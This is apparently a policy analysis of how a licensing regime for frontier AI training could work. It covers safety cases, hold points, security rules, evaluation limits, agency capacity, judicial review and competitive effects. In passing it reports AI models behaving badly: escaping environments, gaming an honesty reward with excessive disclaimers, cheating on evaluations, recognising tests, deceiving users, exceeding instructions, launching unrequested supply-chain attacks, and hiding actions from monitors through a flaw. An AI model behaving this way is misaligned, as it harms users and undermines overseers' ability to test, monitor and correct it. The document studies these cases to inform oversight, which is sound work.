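*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which are arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI developers could use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

On 28 September, a week after its second pause began, OpenAI called for something close to this. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the accompanying checks. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team has to answer it. The documents then go to reviewers who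 include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the argument, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

That last rule is the main reason to rank safety cases first. A safety case has to remain true throughout the run, while a scheduled inspection covers only one moment. If a model escapes its environment during a training task, part of the safety case has been shown to be false, and the developer must stop even if the next inspection is weeks away.

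In OpenAI's version, only people who work for OpenAI have a veto, whereas a licence would also give one to the agency. The licence's effect would then depend on how rigorous an argument the agency demanded. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict. If the agency immediately demanded the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, the condition could in effect halt training. If it accepted the best document a developer could write today, the condition might not constrain training until after an incident.

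Hold points give the agency a fixed time to inspect the model. With four holds of five days each, a 180-day generation would take 200 days, slowing progress by 10%. The tests at each point would have to be good enough to justify that delay. Catching a problem early can also save work. In February, Anthropic discarded only three days of training because it noticed its model gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and had an earlier version to return to.

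An event can also trigger a hold point. Under OpenAI's August rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to its research, safety and security teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty is therefore enough to stop the work, as it would be under a licence. The September proposal would go further by pausing training automatically when nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

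### Internal deployment

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor would not stop the next training run. The developer could keep working with its older model, only more slowly. Let W be the length of the wait and s the number of times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. The wait then adds about:

extra days per generation = W × (1 − 1/s)

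Suppose the wait is 90 days and developing each model generation would otherwise take 180 days. If the new model makes research 10% faster, the wait adds about eight days and slows progress by 4%. If the model doubles the speed of research, the wait adds 45 days and slows progress by 20%, as much as a 45-day review that blocks the next run. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why this condition ranks so high. It would have little effect while models are mediocre researchers, and a larger one as they improved.

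Some proposals would require much longer waits. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses requiring three to nine months of public use before a developer may use a model for internal research. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a nine-month wait would slow progress by about 43%. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the dangers of giving a model access to a developer's research tools and training systems. He would rather require developers to evaluate the model for that work first, though he asks who would set the criteria.

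Internal use of AI models also carries risks outside AI research. In July, OpenAI described a new model that, during an internal evaluation, often kept looking for ways to act outside its closed environment when earlier models would have stopped. But many companies' legal duties still centre on products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to comply with California and European Union law, covers externally deployed models and only some risks from internal use.

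A licence condition on AI self-improvement would be hard to draft because developers use AI throughout their work. Lorica asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline counts as self-improvement, and whether it matters if the agent also runs experiments and picks the best results. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would be simpler but might not affect any developer yet. OpenAI says such self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. A rule that also covered AI-assisted research would affect developers' work immediately.

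An agency would also need to know how companies use their models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Officials could compare these disclosures with a company's logs, but the disclosures would not stop companies from using AI this way.

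### Security and permission to start

Security was the condition that most clearly held up training in 2026. In August OpenAI said a significant number of its research workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to environments that met its new standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now considers training frontier models responsible only without live internet access. Its models practise on saved copies of web pages instead.

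Most of the delay from a security rule comes when a developer first rebuilds its systems. The next training run can use those systems, although the developer still has to pay for monitoring and fix new flaws. Security therefore ranks below safety cases, even though an agency could probably enforce a security rule sooner. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers training security the least controversial of the proposals he discusses.

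A security rule would have to apply wherever the model is used. Anthropic's July incidents happened at outside evaluators, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, so stricter rules for Anthropic's own buildings would not have prevented them. Breaches may also be hard to detect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

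If developers needed permission to start a training run, a refusal would be binding, but before pretraining the agency could judge only the developer's plans, security and record. A quick review might not delay the run, because the developer could apply while it was still preparing data and installing chips. If the agency used these permissions to limit the size of runs, they would belong at the top of the ranking.

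If licences were required only for new pretraining runs, a developer could avoid applying for one by continuing to train an old model. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users more often than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its instructions. But OpenAI still hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same underlying model, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

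### Release, revocation and insurance

The same case shows why approval before release ranks so low. OpenAI lost a product but kept the model and could go on training it. A rule that covers only deployment, like the one in S. 2938, could therefore delay every release without slowing progress. It would still affect training indirectly, because a developer that expected a refusal might train the model more carefully or spend less on it.

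Approval before release would not replace checks during training. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of how badly its models would behave in the July incidents.

Suspension constrains a developer only when an agency uses it or seems likely to. A power to suspend only training would probably be more credible than a power to revoke the whole licence, because officials might hesitate to close a service that hospitals and banks rely on. They could stop the next training run while customers kept using the current model. Suspension ranks in the middle because without it a developer could break the other conditions and treat the fines as a business expense.

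A requirement to carry liability insurance would influence training only if insurers charged much more for risky runs or refused to cover them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires owners of large American reactors to carry private liability insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. For example, $1 billion of AI cover at an annual premium of 2% would cost $20 million a year, which a frontier developer could pay without changing anything. Lorica likes the idea of mandatory insurance but doubts that a market could work while insurers have so little history to base prices on. If insurers refused to cover frontier training at all, they would in effect decide which runs went ahead.

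### Reports and published plans

Many developers already publish plans for when they would stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in the policies it compared, along with plans to test models during training, before deployment and afterwards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework.

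A company can also change its plan. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A law that only required Anthropic to publish its policy would have allowed this. A licence could make the plan binding by requiring the agency to approve any weaker version.

Reports matter more for detecting breaches of other conditions. After the July breach, OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity and notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. Outside evaluators can look for what a company has missed or left out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR and three other assessors. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish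 two reports.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi objects that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. An agency that relied on such reports to enforce a licence would need the unredacted versions.

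### Thresholds that go out of date

Even a strict condition has no effect on a model that falls below the licensing threshold. Better training methods steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. At the rate that Kapoor and Narayanan cited for image classifiers, a 44-fold saving in seven years, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would by then need:

10^26 ÷ 44 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

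That is far below the thresholds in both S. 2938 and the Sanders-Casar bill. The leading developers would probably remain covered because they tend to use the savings for larger training runs, but other companies could build equally capable models without a licence.

Under the U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, the Energy Department must include in its plan for permanent oversight ways to account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, but only Congress could put a new threshold into effect. An agency with the power to adjust the threshold each year, as Sanders and Casar propose, could respond much faster.

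OpenAI has suggested measuring capability more directly. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want shared thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Roughly:

perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gives to the correct next fragment

A model that typically gives the correct fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Before crossing a threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people could still monitor the model.

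This measure would account for better training methods. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them with internal code. OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.

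Nobody can measure a model's perplexity until training is under way, so a regulator could use it to trigger a hold point but not to decide who needs permission to start. A licensing law could use planned computation to determine who needs that permission and measured capabilities to trigger the hold points, and let the agency revise both criteria.

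## Whether an agency could judge a frontier model safe

A hold point or a release approval is only as useful as the agency's ability to judge the model. The NRC, the FDA and the FAA apply different standards, and none requires proof that nothing will go wrong. But they all rely on kinds of evidence that AI developers mostly can't produce yet.

### The three safety standards

By law, a reactor must provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress never defined the phrase and left the regulator to decide what it meant in practice. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for quantifying the risk of an ordinary American power reactor until October 1975, when dozens were already running. Before then, officials imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several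 barriers between the fuel and the public.

The method that appeared in 1975, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into steps. Analysts estimate how often something like a burst pipe might start one, then multiply by the chance that each safety system fails to stop it. The NRC's benchmark is less than one accident that damages the core in 10,000 years of operation. For newer designs it also wants no more than a one-in-ten chance that the containment building then fails. A reactor exactly at both limits would suffer both failures about this often:

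1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per year of operation

In 1986 the NRC also set goals for limiting the risk to people living near a plant. The plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of sudden death in an accident, or to their risk of dying of cancer. But in 1990 the agency decided that the risk calculations were too uncertain for the goals to serve as licensing requirements. It uses the goals to check whether its rules are strict enough, and judges each plant and site separately. That caution looks sensible, since at least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one in every 4,000. One of them was at Chernobyl, though, and its design would not have won an American licence.

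The FDA relies on experiments. A company must provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that its drug works. For decades that usually meant two trials, as a protection against a drug that succeeded once by luck, according to Eyewire's *FDA Officially Shifts to One Trial Standard for New Drug Approvals*. By convention, a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing one trial. Its chance of passing two is:

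0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

Prasad and Makary (2026), who helped lead the FDA, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which could come from animal studies, similar drugs or patients' records. Congress had allowed this since 1997, and the FDA was already doing it for many cancers and rare diseases, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. Lawyers quoted in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* were unsure whether the agency could drop the two-trial standard. A useless drug would pass a single trial 1 time in 40, so approval decisions now depend heavily on how reviewers judge the other evidence.

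Trials are worse at finding rare harms. If none of the n patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as:

3 ÷ n

A side effect that never appears in a trial of 3,000 people could still harm one patient in 1,000. The FDA has no fixed limit for such risks. It weighs them against the drug's benefits and keeps monitoring the drug after approval.

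The FAA does use a number. No single failure in an airliner's systems may cause a catastrophe, and any catastrophic combination of failures must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure came from. Aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so each could have only a hundredth of the total:

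1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Nobody could confirm that failure rate by flying, since it would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent devices each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA says such calculations are generally not enough by themselves. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the agency also accepts evidence that the manufacturer followed a disciplined process for finding and fixing design errors.

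The method can give wrong results if its assumptions are wrong. Boeing expected pilots to correct a malfunction of the 737 MAX's MCAS software quickly, so it rated such a malfunction as less than catastrophic. The ban on catastrophic single failures therefore didn't apply to the software's reliance on one sensor. The FAA's analysis also leaves out sabotage.

### What AI has in their place

| Older evidence | Why it works | Nearest thing in AI | What is missing |
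|---|---|---|---|
| Accident sequences for reactors | Engineers know how pumps and valves fail, and how often | Scenarios in which a model helps make a virus or escapes its developer's control | Probabilities for each step, and confidence that the list is complete |
| Controlled drug trials | Trial patients resemble later patients, and the drug stays the same | Standard sets of tasks, and experts who try to make a model misbehave | Tests that resemble real use, and a product that stays the same |
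| Failure rates of aircraft parts | Separate parts usually fail independently | Layers of training, filters and monitoring | Evidence that the layers fail independently |
| Accident records | Investigators know how many hours aircraft fly | Incident databases and the breaches of 2026 | A count of how often models had the chance to cause harm |

The chance that several safeguards will all fail depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts will all fail together once in a million if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if a single trick defeats all of them. A model clever enough to evade its monitor may well be able to evade its other restraints too.

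Attackers also make a model's safety hard to judge, because people who want dangerous help keep trying until something works, and then they can share it. A tester could show that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million ordinary conversations by running about three million without a failure, which is feasible with software. But that rate wouldn't apply to attackers, who don't pick their questions at random.

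CSET suggests using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, as a starting point for defining the harms a licence should prevent. The work could be slow. NRC staff spent years trying to define a "large release" of radioactivity, a much narrower idea than AI harm, and gave up in 1993.

Early in the history of nuclear power, officials licensed reactors for almost two decades without a way to calculate their overall risk. This weakens the argument that an agency must be able to measure risk before it can license anything. But officials could do this partly because they understood the physics and could put a thick building around the fuel. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that for AI there is "no settled science of frontier assessment".

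### Tests of recent models

In June 2026 METR, the evaluation nonprofit, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated, scoring well without doing the task as intended. METR's estimate was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. If a licence had set a limit of 40 hours, the same test runs could have put the model far below or far above it, depending on how cheating was counted. METR did not consider the figures robust.

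Some models also recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs that it had recognised a test, it misbehaved more often in some tests. Drug regulators don't face this problem, because a drug can't detect that it is in a trial. An agency could make its tests more realistic or inspect a model's internal workings, but it would struggle to prove that a well-behaved model had not recognised the test.

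Government testers have still found dangers. The Next Web reported in September 2026 on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the filters against hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked, the model carried out a simulated software supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The institute published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The results show how the model behaves without its filters, which matters if someone steals it, but they are weaker evidence of how the product customers use behaves. A licensing agency would therefore need to test both the unfiltered model and the product.

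The institute has also measured how well safeguards resist experts. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But between two models released six months apart, the effort experts needed to get help with biological misuse rose about fortyfold. An agency could base a standard on such a test, for example by refusing to license a model if skilled attackers can defeat its safeguards within a set number of hours.

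Finding a dangerous ability is strong evidence that a model is unsafe, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the testers may have used poor methods or the model may have held back. An agency could therefore identify some unsafe models today, but it couldn't credibly certify that the rest were safe.

### Two kinds of error

An agency can approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. If the agency refuses every flagged model, it will refuse:

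5 × 80% = 4 dangerous models

95 × 20% = 19 safe models

The agency would stop four of the five dangerous models, but 19 of its 23 refusals would block safe ones. A stricter pass mark might catch the fifth but block more safe models, so reducing both kinds of error would require a better test.

The agency would struggle even to find out how good its test was. Companies release few frontier models each year, and the agency couldn't observe what a refused model would have done. An approved model might cause no trouble until someone found a new way to misuse it.

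Officials who don't trust their tests still have to give reasons for their decisions. They can easily check that a developer filed a risk assessment, trained its staff and kept minutes of its safety meetings, so the paperwork may become the real test. The FAA's checks on design processes are more useful because decades of flying have shown which processes produce reliable software. AI has no comparable record. An agency that distrusted the paperwork as well might refuse every model above some level of capability, which would amount to a ban that Congress had never voted for. This would be more likely if, as critics of licensing expect, officials already lean towards refusal.

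### Money, staff and access

The nearest American equivalent of an AI licensing agency is a small Commerce Department unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which the administration recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The NRC had a budget of $879 million and nearly 2,900 employees in 2021. If good AI engineers cost $1 million a year each, as Thomas estimated in his plan for an industry body, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for ten of them and leave nothing for computing. Computing could be expensive too, because tests of AI agents on long tasks need many repeated runs.

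The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, head of the parent institute, took over temporarily. By November the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften or bury its findings. If the centre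 issued licences, this arrangement would strengthen the Cato Institute's warning about political abuse.

In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Like the other pending bills, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it first. Even if it passes, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

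A licensing law could immediately solve the problem of getting access to models for testing. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies now decide for each release whether to give outside evaluators access, which they grant under nondisclosure agreements. A company that needed a licence would have to provide access or go without approval. But an agency with access to every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, so it would need security at least as good as the developers' own. It would also have to recruit from a small pool of capable testers, most of whom work for private companies.

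### How courts would review its decisions

A developer that was refused a licence would probably sue. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If Congress required a licence for a "training run" without defining it, a court would decide whether the phrase covered another round of reinforcement learning on an old model. The Court said Congress can still deliberately leave a decision to an agency, for example by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

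*Loper Bright* changed much less about how courts review technical judgements. Judges still ask whether an agency considered the important evidence and explained its decision sensibly. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about the NRC's assumptions on nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* did not overturn that decision. An AI agency would have a good chance of winning in court if it published its tests and applied them consistently, but not if it refused a licence out of general unease.

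The agency could probably also revise its tests as models changed. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids argued that the FDA had changed its evidence requirements after they applied. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, finding that the FDA's refusals of their applications were consistent enough with its earlier guidance. An AI agency that made a sharper change without explaining it would have a weaker defence in court.

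Courts would hear many more challenges to refusals than to approvals. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that doctors who opposed an abortion pill could not challenge the FDA's looser rules for it, because they had not shown that the rules injured them. People who feared a newly approved AI model would often struggle to show an injury too, whereas a developer whose model was refused could easily point to its lost revenue. The threat of lawsuits would therefore push officials towards approval and partly offset their fear of blame for a disaster.

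Even a developer with a strong case might gain little by suing, because a federal lawsuit can easily take more than a year and the model would be out of date by then. Judicial review would protect developers properly only if Congress also gave judges a short deadline.

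## Whether licensing would slow the leading developer or its followers

In practice, a licensing law would affect frontier developers unequally, although a review that delayed each of them by the same number of days would leave their order unchanged. If small developers also need a licence, the cost and uncertainty of getting one will probably hurt them more than the leader. If a high threshold exempts them, they can catch up while the leader waits for its licence. The federal proposals of 2026 include both rules that cover small developers and rules that exempt them.

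### What slows followers

Many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. Under Jayapal's charter framework, every company would need an independent chief safety officer and board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast. Google could easily fill these posts, but they would take up a noticeable share of a 30-person startup's payroll. If a license application and its tests cost $50 million, they would add 2.5% to the cost of a $2 billion training run but 36% to the cost of a $140 million run.

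An inexperienced agency would also probably base its rules on what the best-known companies already do. OpenAI's safety-case procedure, for example, relies on a dissenting report and on several senior reviewers who can each veto a run. If the agency copied it, OpenAI would have to change little, while a small laboratory might not have enough senior people to fill the roles.

Followers also have to raise money for their next model, often before the last one has earned much, while the leader can pay for a delay out of its revenue. An investor who can't tell when the agency will decide, or what it will require, may demand better terms or invest elsewhere.

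### What slows the leader

The leader usually submits the first model with a new capability, so the agency has no earlier decision to follow. The company may have to argue about which tests count and then repeat some of them. The next applicant can study the result and design its application accordingly.

A threshold that only the leader crosses has a more direct effect, because exempt rivals keep working while the leader waits. Some rules also target how the largest companies operate. Jayapal's framework would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Google, which builds models and runs its own data centres, would apparently have to give up either its models or its data centres, while a startup that rents its computing would not have to give up anything. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the restriction would apply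 to particular corporate structures.

### Large and small drug companies

The best-known evidence that approval requirements hurt small firms most comes from the drug industry. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas (not the Thomas who proposed an industry body) grouped American drug companies by research spending and, like Grabowski and colleagues, used British research productivity as the comparison.

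FDA rules caused "devastating" losses of research productivity at smaller American companies. The largest companies had moderate losses, which were apparently more than offset by the extra sales they made because competition was weaker. But anything else that hurt only small American firms would also look like an effect of the FDA.

In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested whether large companies got faster approvals because they had captured the FDA. They found no consistent evidence that political influence sped up approval. They studied 766 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that the FDA had not approved, and used data on lobbying budgets, among other things.

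The FDA's familiarity with frequent applicants explained 30 to 55% of the large firms' advantage. Familiarity and the agency's tendency to favour the first drugs for a disease together explained up to 70%. Carpenter and his co-authors reason that officials can't undo the damage to their reputation from approving a bad drug, so they wait until they know enough. They already know a good deal about a company that has applied many times, and up to a point this helps the company even if its safety record is slightly worse than average.

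An honest AI agency could favour OpenAI or Google for the same reason, and conflict-of-interest rules would not prevent it. But the advantage may not be permanent. Carpenter and colleagues cite research by Mary Olson that found it had disappeared at the FDA in more recent years, and that suggests changing officials' incentives can reduce it.

### The first medical device of its kind

The best evidence that approval takes longer for the first company comes from medical devices. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company with a new kind of high-risk device spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than the second company. Stern estimated that a delay of this length cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a device to market.

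An earlier version, in Stern's dissertation *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), uses data on 847 devices that companies submitted from 1977 to 2007, in 249 narrow product categories. The delay used up 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself.

Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs, each later place in the order of applications for a disease added about 2% to the approval time. Drug applications have well-defined contents, whereas devices range from pacemakers to breast implants and often need new tests.

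Clear instructions seem to have affected approval times much more than the FDA's familiarity with the technology. The agency had reviewed heart defibrillators for years, but when it put a redesigned one in a new product category, the first device in that category still took longer to approve. Stern looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA published evaluation guidance after approving several examples. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. For drug-coated stents, the guidance came six years after the first application.

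AI models are more like devices than drugs in this respect, because nobody has settled what an application for one should contain. An agency could reduce the disadvantage of going first by publishing its tests before anyone applied. But the leading AI developer might go first with every generation of models, since each may raise a danger that the existing guidance doesn't cover, whereas a device company goes first only once for each kind of product.

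The long wait that pioneers face can also hold back followers. The share of heart-device makers that were short of money was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among later entrants. A small AI developer with a new idea might likewise wait for a richer company to go first, and so give up its chance to overtake. Stern's data cover only approved devices, so they don't show how many pioneers gave up before approval.

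Rogers found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for existing devices, innovation increased most among smaller companies with less regulatory experience. This fits the evidence from drug companies. But established device companies also entered the relaxed categories about five times as often as before, so the old rules had kept them out too.

### Reactor vendors and aircraft makers

Both nuclear power and aviation have few manufacturers, but licensing is only part of the reason. In the early 1970s four companies sold most American reactors: Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox. By 2000 the owner of Westinghouse had bought Combustion Engineering's reactor business, and Babcock & Wilcox had long since stopped selling large reactors. All four had gotten their designs through licensing, but American utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

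The $500 million NuScale spent on its application is better evidence of a barrier to newcomers. Many young companies also built test reactors as soon as the Department of Energy let them avoid the NRC, which suggests that licensing had held them back, though a test reactor is also much cheaper than a power plant.

Airliner makers mostly left the market after their planes had won approval. Lockheed decided in 1981 to stop building its TriStar after selling too few, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The Canadian company Bombardier spent about $6 billion on a new jet and got it certified, but ran short of money and sold Airbus control of the programme for a nominal price in 2018. Airbus entered the market with help from European governments, and its first plane won European and American approval in 1974. Certification adds to the cost of an airliner, but a new company also has to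 pay for the design and the factory, and persuade airlines to buy from it.

Frontier AI has high fixed costs too, so it would probably have few leading developers even without a licence.

### European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU. It doesn't require them to get permission to operate, so it is evidence about the burden of compliance rather than the burden of waiting for approval.

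Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, audience measurement and other services during 2018. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. Vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of the year, but concentration among advertising vendors was still 6.3% higher.

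The rebound is hard to interpret. Regulators issued few fines in 2018 and didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore parts of the law. Websites' use of vendors had also been growing for years, and the study had no good comparison group to show what would have happened without the GDPR.

The law may also have helped large vendors because a website owner worried about fines may trust Google more than an unknown company to comply. A hospital might likewise buy a licensed developer's model rather than a smaller rival's, even if the rival was legally exempt from licensing.

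The effect on smartphone apps was larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, which suggests that not all of the missing apps were worthless, though many may have been.

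Many app makers are tiny compared with any company that can train a frontier model, so the percentages in the privacy studies are unlikely to apply to frontier developers. The studies are a better guide to the effects of a licensing law that also covered the thousands of firms that adapt or resell models.

### Who each threshold would catch

Neither S. 2938 nor Anthropic's draft requires a licence, but Congress could use the threshold in either to decide which developers need one. S. 2938 covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how much its developer earns. Anthropic based its October draft on a framework it published in June 2026. According to Baker Botts, the framework would apply to developers of very large models if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research.

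Most leading developers don't publish how much computing they use, so some of these entries are estimates.

| Developer | S. 2938 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Meta | Probably | Yes, because of its research spending |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Only if their own models are large enough | Only if their own models are large enough |
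| Alibaba, ByteDance | Possibly, for models they offer in the United States | Possibly, for models they offer in the United States |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Not for their main 2025 models | Unclear, because neither publishes full accounts |
| Startup with one very large model and few customers | Yes | No, unless its research costs more than $1 billion a year |
| Company that substantially modifies a very large open model | Yes, on a literal reading | Probably not |

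DeepSeek's V3, the basis of the Chinese company's best-known models of 2025, uses 37 billion weights for each fragment of text and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's training compute was about a thirtieth of the threshold in S. 2938 and a third of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Either bill would have left DeepSeek free to continue while its American rivals complied.

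The two thresholds differ most for a well-funded startup. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $140 million

S. 2938 would cover a startup that spent slightly more than this, but Anthropic's framework would exempt it until it earned or spent much more. The exemption would spare promising followers the cost of a licence, but it would also apply to followers with dangerous models.

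As computing gets cheaper, a licence with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations might slow mainly the leaders at first and small developers later.

### A 45-day hold

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records. That is about 120 days. If developers otherwise kept to their own schedules, a review would change the lag between their releases as follows:

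new lag = old lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

| Case | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | New lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader needs a licence | 45 days | None | 75 days |
| Both need one and wait equally long | 45 days | 45 days | 120 days |
| Both need one, but the leader waits 34% longer, like Stern's pioneers | 60 days | 45 days | 105 days |
| Both need one, but an inexperienced follower waits twice as long | 45 days | 90 days | 165 days |

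In these examples, the leader loses 45 days of its lead if followers are exempt, but only 15 if every developer needs a licence and the leader applies first. The threshold for requiring a licence would therefore matter more than the order of applications.

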